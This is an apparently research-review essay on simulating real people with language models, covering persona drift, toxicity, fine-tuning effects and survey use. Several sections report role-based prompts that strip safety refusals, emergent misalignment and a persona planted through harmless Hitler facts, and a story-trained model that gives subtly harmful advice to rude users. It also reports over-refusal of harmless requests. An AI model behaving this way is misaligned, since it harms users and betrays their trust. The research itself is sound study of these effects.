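The sample is too small to show whether the simulation can pass for him. With 13 correct choices in 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 43 to 82 percent. The game also hardly tests views, so a simulation could do well with very little information about the person's opinions. Players talk for at most ten minutes about situations such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. In the human rounds, they could be disqualified for asking personal questions unrelated to the topic. Afterward, they mostly mentioned word choice, typing habits, and how organized or outgoing someone seemed, and rarely mentioned values or preferences.

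### A hundred rounds in character

A simulation's own replies accumulate as a conversation gets longer. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this on seven models playing eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, Michael Scott from *The Office* and the computer HAL 9000. Each model received a description of about a hundred words and an instruction to stay in character.

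The models then went through two kinds of conversation, each just over 100 rounds long. One was an interview about the character's life and opinions, with questions about childhood or favorite books. The other consisted of ordinary requests that people had made to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. To measure change, the researchers asked the same test questions at ten points in each conversation, from before the first message to after the last. They kept the test questions out of the conversation itself, so any difference in the answers had to come from the earlier rounds.

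As the conversations went on, ratings of the models' replies fell for knowledge of the character, style and staying in the role. They fell faster in conversations made up of ordinary requests. The models' scores on a personality interview moved away from the characters' scores and toward those of the same models with no character assigned. Answers to questions about the character's life and expertise also got worse, by about the same amount in both kinds of conversation.

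None of the conversations exceeded the length the models could handle. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the short description has less effect as the conversation grows, so the model returns to its default behavior. This fits other evidence that models have a measurable internal direction toward the default assistant. The content of the conversation may also matter. After fifty requests for recipes and travel plans, much of the text the model is given is helpful advice, which is a poor example of how Gaston talks.

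At the start, the models also followed general instructions less well when playing a character than when not. In the interviews, this gap gradually closed, but only because the models were dropping the character.

### What a model judge can tell

Another language model gave most of these ratings because there were too many replies for any team to read. To check it, one of the researchers rated 250 items. On the five-point ratings of knowledge, style and role, the researcher and the model agreed exactly 64 percent of the time and within one point 94 percent of the time. When choosing the better of two answers, they agreed 72 percent of the time on questions about the character but only 58 percent on general instructions, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Wang and colleagues also warn that a model judging style may be biased toward text it generated itself.

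The characters also faded by a measure that didn't rely on this judge. The researchers searched for combinations of words that distinguished a model in character from the same model without a character, and found 41 percent fewer after the full conversation than before it began.

A model judge's scores are weaker evidence about a real person's views than about a fictional character's. In this study, a reply earned the top score for knowledge if it was fully consistent with the character's background. An invented opinion can meet that standard whenever the background doesn't cover the subject. This does little harm with Gaston, who has no opinions beyond the ones his writers gave him. But Denise has a view on electric trucks whether or not she gave it in her interview. On questions outside the source data, a judge that has only her interview cannot distinguish her view from a plausible guess.

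### Harmful requests

The study also tested whether models would help with harmful requests, which it mixed with harmless ones that use similar words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python script. At the start of a conversation, models playing a character answered more of the harmful requests than models without one, and also refused more of the harmless ones. As the conversation went on, they refused harmful requests more often and behaved more like the model without a character. One model playing the vampire Lestat answered a question about causing pain when it came first, but refused it after 102 rounds.

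Refusals of harmless requests, however, became more frequent in the interviews, so the longer conversations did not simply improve the models' judgment. The risk from harmful answers was still greatest at the beginning. This part of the study has the most reliable measurements, because the judge and the researcher agreed on 98 percent of refusals.

A developer who tested only the first few replies would catch most of the harmful answers seen here but would completely miss the loss of the character, which happens later.

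### From fictional characters to real people

It isn't clear how much of this applies to a simulation of Denise. The models already knew these characters from their training text but can learn about Denise only from her source data, so they could lose her voice and views more easily. But a conversation dilutes a 6,500-word interview much less than a 100-word description. Denise is also less extreme than a vampire, so a simulation of her could drift toward the default assistant without anyone noticing.

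The chats in *Who are you?* involved a real person but provide little evidence about drift. In the rounds with human players, a chat came to about 64 messages of seven words each, or roughly 450 words. The simulation's prompt contained about 31,000 tokens, most of them old messages, so the source data was always much longer than the conversation.

The method of Luz de Araujo and colleagues would work for real people with few changes. Denise could answer a set of questions in advance, and researchers could put the same questions to her simulation at ten points in a long conversation about truck parts. Comparing its answers with hers would show, without a model judge, whether the simulation loses her views as well as her voice.

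### Keeping the simulation in character

In the long-conversation study, larger models lost less of the character between the first and last rounds, but the loss was still significant in the largest ones tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study measured no other remedy. All seven models date from 2025, so newer ones may stay in character for longer.

Another option is to repeat the description during the conversation, which should help if dilution is the cause, but the study did not test this. The researchers suggest, also without testing it, giving the model the description and only the parts of the conversation relevant to the current message. This would keep most of the recipes and travel plans out of the prompt, but the model might miss something the user mentioned earlier.

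Some simulations already work in a similar way. Park and colleagues gave theirs a fresh prompt for each batch of survey questions. Wellyanto and colleagues rebuilt their prompt after every message, adding newly retrieved passages from the archive. Neither team compared this with a single long conversation, so we don't know how much it helped.

Repetition is also more likely to preserve a voice than to supply missing views. A reminder that Denise is blunt and dislikes small talk applies to every message she might send. But if the interview doesn't include her opinion on extended warranties, repeating it won't add that opinion.

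## Do prompted simulations turn toxic, or too agreeable?

In the long-conversation study, models playing a character helped with more harmful requests than the same models did without one. This is evidence for only the first of three separate claims about toxicity: that giving a model a role makes harmful output more likely, that a simulation is more toxic than the person it represents, and that it gets more toxic as questions move away from its source data. Researchers have tested the first claim many times, but they have compared simulations with real people's hostility in only a few studies and seem not to have tested the effect of distance from the source data.

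"Toxic" also has more than one meaning. Toxicity-scoring software measures rude or disrespectful language, while safety tests measure how often a model helps with dangerous requests, which it can do politely. Neither would detect dishonesty in a polite simulation.

### Whether a role makes harmful output more likely

The best-known evidence comes from *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (March 2023), in which Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues gave ChatGPT 90 roles and collected about half a million responses. Most roles were public figures such as politicians, journalists and dictators, and the only source data was a name or a short label. ChatGPT made remarks about countries, religions, professions and other groups, and completed unfinished sentences. Software scored each response for toxicity from 0 to 1.

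| Role | Toxicity of remarks | Requests for toxic remarks answered | Toxicity of completed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |

Later work often cites the paper's finding that a role can make ChatGPT up to six times as toxic. An increase that large fits roles like "a terrible person," which had a toxicity score of 0.64. Most of the requests for remarks also asked for something negative. When the request was neutral, the average toxicity across roles fell from 0.28 to 0.17, but more than 8 percent of the responses scored above 0.5. When the task was to complete sentences, even the dictator roles scored only slightly higher than ChatGPT without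 a role.

ChatGPT answered nearly three times as many requests for toxic remarks when given the role of "a normal person" as it did without a role. A role can apparently weaken refusals even when it isn't hostile.

Deshpande and colleagues did not compare ChatGPT's responses with how the public figures really spoke. Across roles, toxicity had a correlation of 0.7 with the probability an older OpenAI model gave that the figure was a bad person, so ChatGPT may have been imitating the figures' reputations. Its toxicity score was 0.35 as Richard Nixon and 0.13 as Nelson Mandela, but we can't tell from these scores whether either portrayal was more toxic than the real man.

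Newer models still respond to roles this way. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, put short personality descriptions into the prompts of four open models and then made harmful requests. On average, 17 to 32 percent of responses were unsafe. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 17.3 percent with a description and 3.3 percent without. But several descriptions were of manipulative or narcissistic people, which raises the averages. With a description of someone conscientious and agreeable, Llama's rate was only 3.8 percent.

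Adding five harmless conversations in character reduced Llama's average to 5.9 percent and Gemma 3's from 31.6 to 2.8 percent, but helped the two Qwen models much less. An interview with Denise is also mostly harmless material in her own voice, so it might be safer than a one-paragraph description of her, though the study did not test this.

Some roles reduce harm. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), telling models to act as a safety monitor made them refuse more harmful requests on every benchmark. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared the task preferences of 16 roles with those of a model without a role, and only the "evil" role's preferences ran in the opposite direction. So the content of a role seems to matter much more than having a role at all.

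### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues' work on the Assistant Axis, described earlier, offers a partial explanation of why roles can weaken safety training. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it produces each word. The researchers looked for a direction in these activations that separates the default assistant from other characters.

For each of the 275 roles, the models answered 240 questions under five differently worded prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged how fully each response expressed the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the suitable responses, did the same for the default assistant, and subtracted:

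Assistant Axis = average activations of the default assistant − average activations of the fully played roles

A response's position on the axis is how far its activations extend in this direction. The generalist and interpreter roles are close to the default assistant. The roles least like it include fools, zealots and narcissists in two of the three models, and poets and pirates in the third.

The researchers gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then asked it a harmful question. They tested 2,750 combinations of role and first question, pairing each with 440 different harmful questions. The further the first response was from the default assistant, the more often the model then gave a harmful answer. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so this distance accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation in how often it did so.

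Harmfulness also depends partly on the role. Angels and demons are about equally far from the default assistant, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers. Responses close to the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that moving away from the default assistant makes it possible, but not certain, that a model will take on harmful traits.

They also changed the position directly, by adding the axis to the activations while the model was responding. They tested this with prompts that other researchers had designed to get harmful answers by assigning the model a role. These prompts got harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with at most 4.5 percent for the same questions without a role. Pushing the models toward the default assistant reduced harmful answers considerably. Pushing them further away increased harmful answers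 only slightly, perhaps because the prompts had already moved the models most of the way.

None of the 275 roles simulated a real person from an interview. A simulation of Denise, the parts clerk from Ohio, would presumably lie closer to the consultant role than the ghost role does, but nobody has measured its position. The researchers also tested only three fairly small open models, and no frontier models.

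### What stabilizing a model may cost

Lu and colleagues used the axis to build a safeguard that they call activation capping. It sets a minimum position:

new position = the larger of the current position and the minimum

Responses already above the minimum don't change. The researchers set the minimum near the default assistant's average position and applied it in about an eighth of Qwen 3's layers and a fifth of Llama 3.3's. This reduced harmful answers to the role-based prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering the models' scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence.

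None of those tests measures how well a model plays a role. The closest evidence is one example in which Qwen 3 played a broker of inside information. With capping, it still accepted the role but refused the illegal requests or suggested legal alternatives, which is safer but less faithful to the character.

Another experiment suggests that capping could harm a simulation more than that. When asked to be a lawyer or an economist, the models usually still described themselves as AI systems. When the researchers pushed them away from the default assistant, they more often claimed a human name, birthplace or years of experience, and some turned mystical when pushed too far. Becoming someone else therefore seems to require some movement away from the assistant, which capping limits. A capped simulation of Denise might behave more like an assistant that has read her file. Capping also requires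 access to the model's activations, so a builder who uses a closed model through a company's interface can't apply it.

### Simulated people who are too agreeable

Whether a simulation is more toxic than the person it represents depends on both the person and the model, so the only way to tell is to compare the two. In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, the simulations mostly erred toward being too agreeable. Compared with their human counterparts, they expressed more trust in others, rated people who donate to both political parties more favorably, and expressed more support for regulating hidden fees. They also seemed more likely to choose the more socially acceptable answer.

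The simulations readily accepted hiring algorithms and targeted advertising, and they favored technology more generally. They reported using platforms such as Netflix and TikTok less than the participants did. Peng and colleagues describe the overall pattern as both "pro-human" and "pro-technology," but "pro-human" doesn't always fit, because the simulations rated the same kind of creative idea lower when it came from a human.

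The team had not predicted these leanings and noticed them across studies with different subjects, so each needs a separate test. They also come from survey answers, which can't be rude in the way a message can. Still, they are about what one would expect from simulations that stay too close to a polite, well-informed assistant. Someone testing an unpopular fee or an intrusive advertisement on such simulations would probably underestimate how annoyed real customers will be.

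### Playing people who behave badly

If models are too agreeable by default, they should have the most trouble simulating disagreeable people. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Models received a character profile and a scene and continued the story. A judge model deducted points for anything out of character.

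| Kind of character | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| Morally exemplary | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Self-serving | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

Scores drop most between flawed but good characters and self-serving ones. This is worrying for simulations of ordinary people, because few people are villains but most sometimes put themselves first. Denise, for example, might exaggerate a competing offer when she haggles over a car. When playing villains, the models lost the most points on hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness.

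Softening a character doesn't necessarily make the text less toxic. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to seduce a suspicious king to get into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match with insults and physical threats. Toxicity software would probably rate that version as more toxic than the original, even though the model removed the deceit that defined the character.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. That is plausible, but they did not compare models with and without it. Their explanation also fits poorly with their finding that models lost more points when portraying loyalty in morally exemplary characters (3.43) than when portraying cruelty in villains (3.33). Complicated characters may be harder to write regardless of their morals.

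Models can express hostile attitudes when asked directly in a questionnaire. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 played eight toxic characters and gave answers that showed little regard for care or fairness. Acting on such attitudes in a scene takes more than choosing a low rating, because the character has to conceal something or wait for the right moment.

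### Simulated and real social media users

Social media provides a more direct comparison, because researchers can see how hostile the real person was. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 US presidential election. Six models replied to tweets these people had answered. The prompt included only the person's political leaning in one version, and their profile and 30 of their tweets in the other.

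About 5 percent of the real replies were toxic. Simulations given only a person's political leaning produced toxic replies less often than the people they represented. Adding the person's tweets made the simulations more toxic, and those based on Google's Gemini and Gemma exceeded the human rate.

The researchers also ranked each simulated reply against the 30 tweets in its prompt. If a simulation had matched the person's usual range, about half of its replies would have been more toxic than the person's median tweet, but with nearly all the models, more than half were. Replies from the Google models were often at least as toxic as the most toxic tweet in the prompt. This comparison probably overstates the problem, because people may also be ruder when answering a heated political post than in their other tweets. The comparison with people's real replies to the same posts is fairer, and it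 showed the clearest excess toxicity in the Google models.

The simulations exaggerated politics in a similar way. When DeepSeek was told only that a user was politically neutral, 71 percent of its replies were neutral, but this fell to 13 percent when it also had the user's tweets. Nudo and colleagues suggest that models pick out a person's most noticeable traits and overuse them. If so, a simulation of someone who loses their temper twice a month may be angry all the time. All six models tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may exaggerate less.

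Other studies compare toxicity only at the group level. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) simulated a technology forum on the site Voat and found an average toxicity of 0.143, compared with 0.119 on the real forum. The difference is small because two larger errors partly cancel out. Simulated posts that started a discussion were nearly four times as toxic as real ones (0.116 against 0.031), but simulated comments were milder than real comments (0.161 against 0.189).

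In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. The toxicity score was one of the best clues for telling the imitations from real replies, and on X and Reddit it became relatively more important after the researchers improved the prompts. Their method does not show whether the models were too hostile or too mild. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers that reviews such simulations, reports that simulated users often drift toward agreement when they talk to one another.

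These results make it hard to say whether simulations are generally more or less toxic than people. With little source data, they tend to be too polite. When the source data contains hostile messages, some models repeat and exaggerate the hostility.

### Toxicity and distance from the source data

No study appears to measure whether a simulation of a real person becomes more toxic as questions move away from its source data. Nudo and colleagues varied how much the model knew about each person, but every conversation was about politics. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of personal attributes on new questions, but they measured which answer a model preferred, not how hostile it was.

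Indirect evidence suggests that simulations are more likely to turn bland than toxic. When the source data contains little about a question, simulations tend to fall back on the model's default answer, and the default assistant is rarely rude. The clearest increase in toxicity in the X study came from adding source data.

The subject of a question could still matter, apart from how far it lies from the source data. Lu and colleagues found that requests for technical explanations or practical instructions kept models close to the default assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own inner life moved them away. Suppose the source data is an interview about Denise's work, and someone asks her simulation about grief. The question might move the simulation away from the default assistant because it is about grief, and it could do so even if she had discussed grief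 at length in the interview.

Hostility might also carry over from one subject to another. In the HugAgent study, one model seems to have applied people's remarks about surveillance cameras to questions about housing. A model given a year of someone's angry political posts could similarly sound angry in a conversation about gardening.

A test would need people who have written about several subjects. Researchers could build each simulation from posts on one subject, have it reply to messages on that subject and on others, and compare every reply with the person's own:

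excess toxicity = toxicity of the simulation's reply − toxicity of the person's reply

If moving away from the source data makes simulations toxic, then the difference between a simulation's toxicity and the person's own should grow as topics become less related to that data. Researchers need to subtract the person's own toxicity on each topic, because someone who is patient about gardening may be vicious about football.

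## What happens when a model is trained on one person or character?

Most of the simulations described so far get their character from a prompt, and without it the model is the default assistant again. Fine-tuning on Denise's messages would instead change the model itself. The model could learn what she said about particular subjects, or only to write short sentences like hers, or it could shift toward the kind of person who writes such messages. That last change could also affect its answers on subjects the messages never mention.

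A prompt can't fully undo such training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had refused every harmful request in their test and fine-tuned it until it accepted all of them. When they prompted the fine-tuned model to refuse, it still accepted 26 percent. The original model accepted 76 percent when prompted to accept.

### Emergent misalignment

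In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found the first clear evidence that narrow training can change a model's whole character. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice did not change in this way.

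The team looked for what had changed inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after the bad training, then tested which ones affected behavior. The feature with the strongest effect is active mainly on quotes from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other important features were related to sarcasm.

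Wang and colleagues suggest that the bad training strengthens one of the nastier characters from pre-training. Such a character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad car advice, so strengthening it is one way to fit the training examples. But the character also has views on money, power and other people, which appear in the model's answers on other subjects. Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to nearly eliminate the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code.

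### Harmless facts about Hitler

Training a model on facts about a person is a closer parallel to simulating Denise than training it on deliberately bad advice. In an experiment published in December 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless biographical facts that matched Adolf Hitler, none of which identified him on its own. According to *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), such training can make a model adopt the person's character on unrelated subjects, including ethics and everyday life, sometimes with harmful results.

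Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of these facts, such as his birthplace, favorite music and daily habits. The model's answers to questions about its identity matched Hitler 71 percent of the time after two passes through the data and 99 percent after five. They then tried to reverse the change with a prompt full of facts that fit an AI system, such as not needing glasses because it has no body. This recovered 68 percent of the lost alignment (a score for how free the answers were of harmful views) after two passes, but only 14 percent after five.

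The same facts also worked in a prompt, without training. Llama 3.3 began to answer as Hitler after about six of them. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on the five main test questions, and from 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. A model can therefore infer a whole character from a few details in either its training data or a prompt, but a character learned in training persists into the next conversation.

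These experiments come closest to extrapolating a particular person beyond the data, but most of the extrapolation relied on the model's earlier training. That training text contains a great deal about Hitler, so the 90 facts only had to identify him. Prompts with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced essentially no change of character, and Berczi and colleagues conclude that the facts must fit a coherent character who is well represented in the training text. Denise is not well represented there, so facts about her would more likely identify a type of person, such as a parts clerk in the Midwest, and the model might fill in the rest from a stereotype.

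The scores measure whether the model identified itself as Hitler and whether its answers were harmful, not whether Hitler would have given those answers.

### Whether the model accepts the character's beliefs

A model can claim to be someone without treating that person's beliefs as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each, they collected 120 false statements the person would probably have believed. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light waves travel through an invisible ether.

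The researchers then used a truth probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true or false. They scaled the probe's output so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. In a second test, they had the model make one of the claims and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a third, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

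The researchers compared several ways of producing a character. Ordinary fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character. A longer procedure, Open Character Training, starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview. The model learns to prefer answers based on that description over its own, and then trains on self-descriptions written in character. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on bad medical advice, which made it misaligned. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3.

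| Training | Shift toward "true" on the probe | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the misaligned model was tested on different statements, such as denials of historical atrocities. The 0.12 figure is also a little uncertain because the paper gives the same number elsewhere for a slightly different comparison. But the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the other two methods is large on both behavioral tests.

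After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered identity questions in character 98 percent of the time. When challenged, they gave up most of the character's false beliefs but stood by 65 percent of the true statements that the character would also have believed. They often backed down while still speaking in character. Prompts alone also changed what the models said but had little effect on the probe.

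A simulation of Denise trained on a few hundred of her messages might therefore state her opinion when asked and drop it as soon as a friend disagreed. That would be a serious error if Denise is stubborn, and a test that asked only one question would miss it. Sturgeon and colleagues studied factual claims, though, and there is no correct opinion on county taxes for a model to fall back on. They also note that a truth probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds.

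Sturgeon and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the impression of Berczi and colleagues, whose early experiments suggested that fine-tuning goes deeper than role-play. One possible reason is that Sturgeon and colleagues made the role explicit by testing their fine-tuned models with a prompt that described the character, whereas the Hitler facts didn't include anyone's name.

### Traits on unfamiliar subjects

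A trait that a model learns from training on one subject can spread to others. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5 answer 6,000 questions each on health, careers and car maintenance in the character of an evil, a flattering or a fact-inventing assistant. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, on the answers for one subject at a time and tested them on subjects they had not seen. Flattery and invention appeared strongly on the new subjects, while the evil trait was weaker.

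Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed after training on the evil character, so the models had not simply become worse at answering. Ordinary wrong advice lowered those scores but produced almost no misalignment. This differs from the OpenAI team's result with GPT-4o and shows that bad examples don't always produce a bad character. Su and colleagues used data in which the malice was obvious, so their models had much less to infer.

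Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the spread more exactly. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers about one subject, varied the training settings, and counted how often the trait appeared on that subject and on others. The two rates followed a simple relation:

z(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × z(rate on the training subject)

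Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 2.3 percent becomes −2, 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. The slope β describes how quickly the trait spreads as the model learns it. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models. A line fitted to four of them predicted the fifth very well for flattery (median R² of 0.94) and less well for unsafe advice (0.67).

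Common ways of restraining training hardly changed the slope. They reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less. For unsafe advice, updating only the last three layers had a larger effect. In models trained on medical questions and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were updated and 0.37 when only the last three were.

Suppose 2.3 percent of a model's home repair answers are unsafe when half its medical answers are. If training continues until 84 percent of the medical answers are unsafe, the rate for home repairs rises to about 8.5 percent with a slope of 0.63, or about 5.2 percent with a slope of 0.37.

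For flattery, the choice of layers made no difference. Models that learned to flatter people who asked legal questions were about as likely to flatter people who asked about finance or sports. Both studies found that flattery spreads more easily than malice, perhaps because it departs less from the default assistant's behavior.

Mukherjee and colleagues treat spreading mostly as something to prevent, since the traits they studied are harmful. In a simulation, how much a trait should spread depends on the person. If Denise is sarcastic with everyone, a model of her should be sarcastic on every subject. But if she is sarcastic at the parts counter and gentle at church, a model that is equally sarcastic in both places misrepresents her, even though it has learned a trait she really has.

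### Traits that reach the default assistant

A trained trait can also spread from the simulation to the default assistant. Zhao and colleagues studied this with 120 fine-tuned models. They taught two base models four habits, including flattery and mentioning goblins, under 15 different prompts, and measured how far each habit stayed with its prompt:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

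Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. The more the model's internal activity under a prompt differed from its default state, the more the habit was limited to that prompt (the correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other). When a model had already learned the goblin habit with no special prompt, the habit spread almost everywhere after later goblin training under another prompt, and narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 percentage points.

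The characters in the training data also affect how a model behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on short stories in which all the characters are human. In one experiment, 100 of 6,000 stories showed a helpful character who starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After fine-tuning on these stories, GPT-4.1 gave subtly harmful advice in 16 percent of ordinary conversations with a rude user, but never with a polite one.

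The assistant also picked up preferences that no character stated. Some stories used only body language to suggest that a character liked or disliked working on spreadsheets. The model Kimi K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66 percent of the time after training on stories in which the character liked spreadsheets, 43 percent after neutral stories, and 16 percent after stories in which the character disliked them.

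Characters who resembled the assistant had the most influence. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 percent. In stories that were otherwise the same, it also copied characters with a Yale sweatshirt or a Harvard diploma more often than characters from less prestigious universities (49.6 versus 21.7 percent).

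Denise spends her working day answering questions about truck parts. Because the default assistant also answers questions, her habits might spread to it more easily than a vampire's would. A builder could reduce this risk by training under a prompt that clearly names her, or by keeping her character in a separate add-on to the weights that is active only when needed. Zhao and colleagues also confined a habit to its training prompt by penalizing changes to the model's behavior in a reference role.

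### Training on an ordinary person's messages

The experiments above used characters with one strong trait that followed a regular pattern in the data. Ten years of Denise's messages would be mostly routine, with some kindness, some bad temper and the occasional lie.

When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, or once 75 percent were insecure code. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5 percent bad examples, before any harmful answers appeared. These thresholds may not apply to Denise, because snapping at a supplier shows much less malice than giving dangerous medical advice.

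*Story Imprinting* suggests that rare behavior can affect what a model learns when it follows a clear pattern. This could help a simulation, since a model that learned to be curt only with rude customers would be more faithful than one that was slightly curt with everybody. But in the stories, every insult led to sabotage. Denise probably lets most insults pass, and she may snap at one because of a bad night's sleep that her messages never mention.

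Training on human-written text can also disturb a model, regardless of who wrote the text. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code and answers to questions, some good and some bad. Good and bad data had similar effects. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but mainly when they had also become incoherent. The toxic persona feature was not very active. Having GPT-4o slightly reword the training answers reduced both the misalignment and the incoherence, so part of the cause may be that human writing differs from what the model would write itself.

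Fine-tuning can also make a model ruder for reasons unrelated to any one person. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that training on Dolly, a general collection of instructions and answers, made a Mistral model's harmful responses more toxic. A Llama model also complied with more harmful requests, but the toxicity of its responses changed much less.

In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), researchers had a model reply to 128 toxic messages. Before fine-tuning, none of its replies exceeded the researchers' toxicity threshold. After fine-tuning on Reddit conversations, 3.1 to 13.3 percent did, depending on the version. Some versions also received the history of the user they were answering, but the researchers traced the toxicity to the Reddit text as a whole, not to that history.

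Direct tests of models trained on one person's data have mostly measured how closely the model resembles the person. The model trained on Daniel Dennett's work sometimes had his style without his views, and the fine-tuned models that predicted survey answers well had learned mainly from other participants. Guo and colleagues came closest to the case of Denise by training a model on a volunteer's private messages. Retraining all the model's weights on the messages made it much worse, so they trained a small add-on instead. Adding older messages made the wording of the replies more similar to the volunteer's until the messages covered about eight years. Beyond that, the benefit leveled off and then declined slightly.

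Guo and colleagues did not test whether the training also made the model more hostile, more dishonest or easier to talk out of an opinion. Wellyanto and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so their results can't show this either.

To test for wider changes, researchers would need to compare Denise's model with one trained on someone else. They could train the second model on the same number of messages from a colleague who rarely loses his temper, then give both models questions that neither set of messages covers. If both models became ruder by the same amount, the cause would be the training process rather than Denise's messages. If only hers did, the researchers could ask Denise the same questions to find out whether she is as rude as the model.

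## What can be left to an agent that speaks or acts for a person?

Any simulation of Denise will sometimes be wrong about her. How much that matters depends on how its answers are used. A researcher who adds simulated answers to a survey can estimate the error and correct for it, and Denise can fix a draft email before she sends it. But once an agent has sold her truck, it is too late to correct a mistake. If she is unconscious in a hospital, she may never learn what a simulation said on her behalf.

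### Adding simulated answers to a study

Research tolerates the most error, because a researcher usually wants an average and can check it against some real people. Suppose a panel holds source data on 10,000 people, and the budget covers asking 200 of them, chosen at random, a new question. Simulations can answer it for all 10,000. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) describes a standard way to combine the two, called prediction-powered inference, in which the real answers correct the simulated ones:

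estimate = average real answer + λ × (average prediction for the other 9,800 − average prediction for the 200)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the predictions count. Say the 200 people average 60 on a 100-point scale, their own simulations average 66, and the simulations of everyone else average 69. With λ at 1, the estimate is 60 + (69 − 66), or 63. The simulated answers are 6 points too high in both groups, so the error cancels. The 3-point difference between the simulated averages means that the other 9,800 people would probably answer a little higher than the 200 did.

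That information is only as good as the per-question correlation, r. With a very large number of simulated respondents and the best choice of λ, the only uncertainty left comes from the part of people's answers that the predictions don't explain, which is 1 − r² of the variance. The researcher can then reach the same precision with that fraction of the people. For n human respondents and N further people who have only a simulated answer, the limit is:

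largest share of human respondents saved = r² ÷ (1 + n/N)

A correlation of 0.20, about the average in the 19 new studies, therefore reduces the number of human respondents needed by at most 4 percent, and a correlation of 0.50 reduces it by at most 25 percent. Halving the number would take a correlation of 0.71. If N is no larger than n, each of these reductions is half as large.

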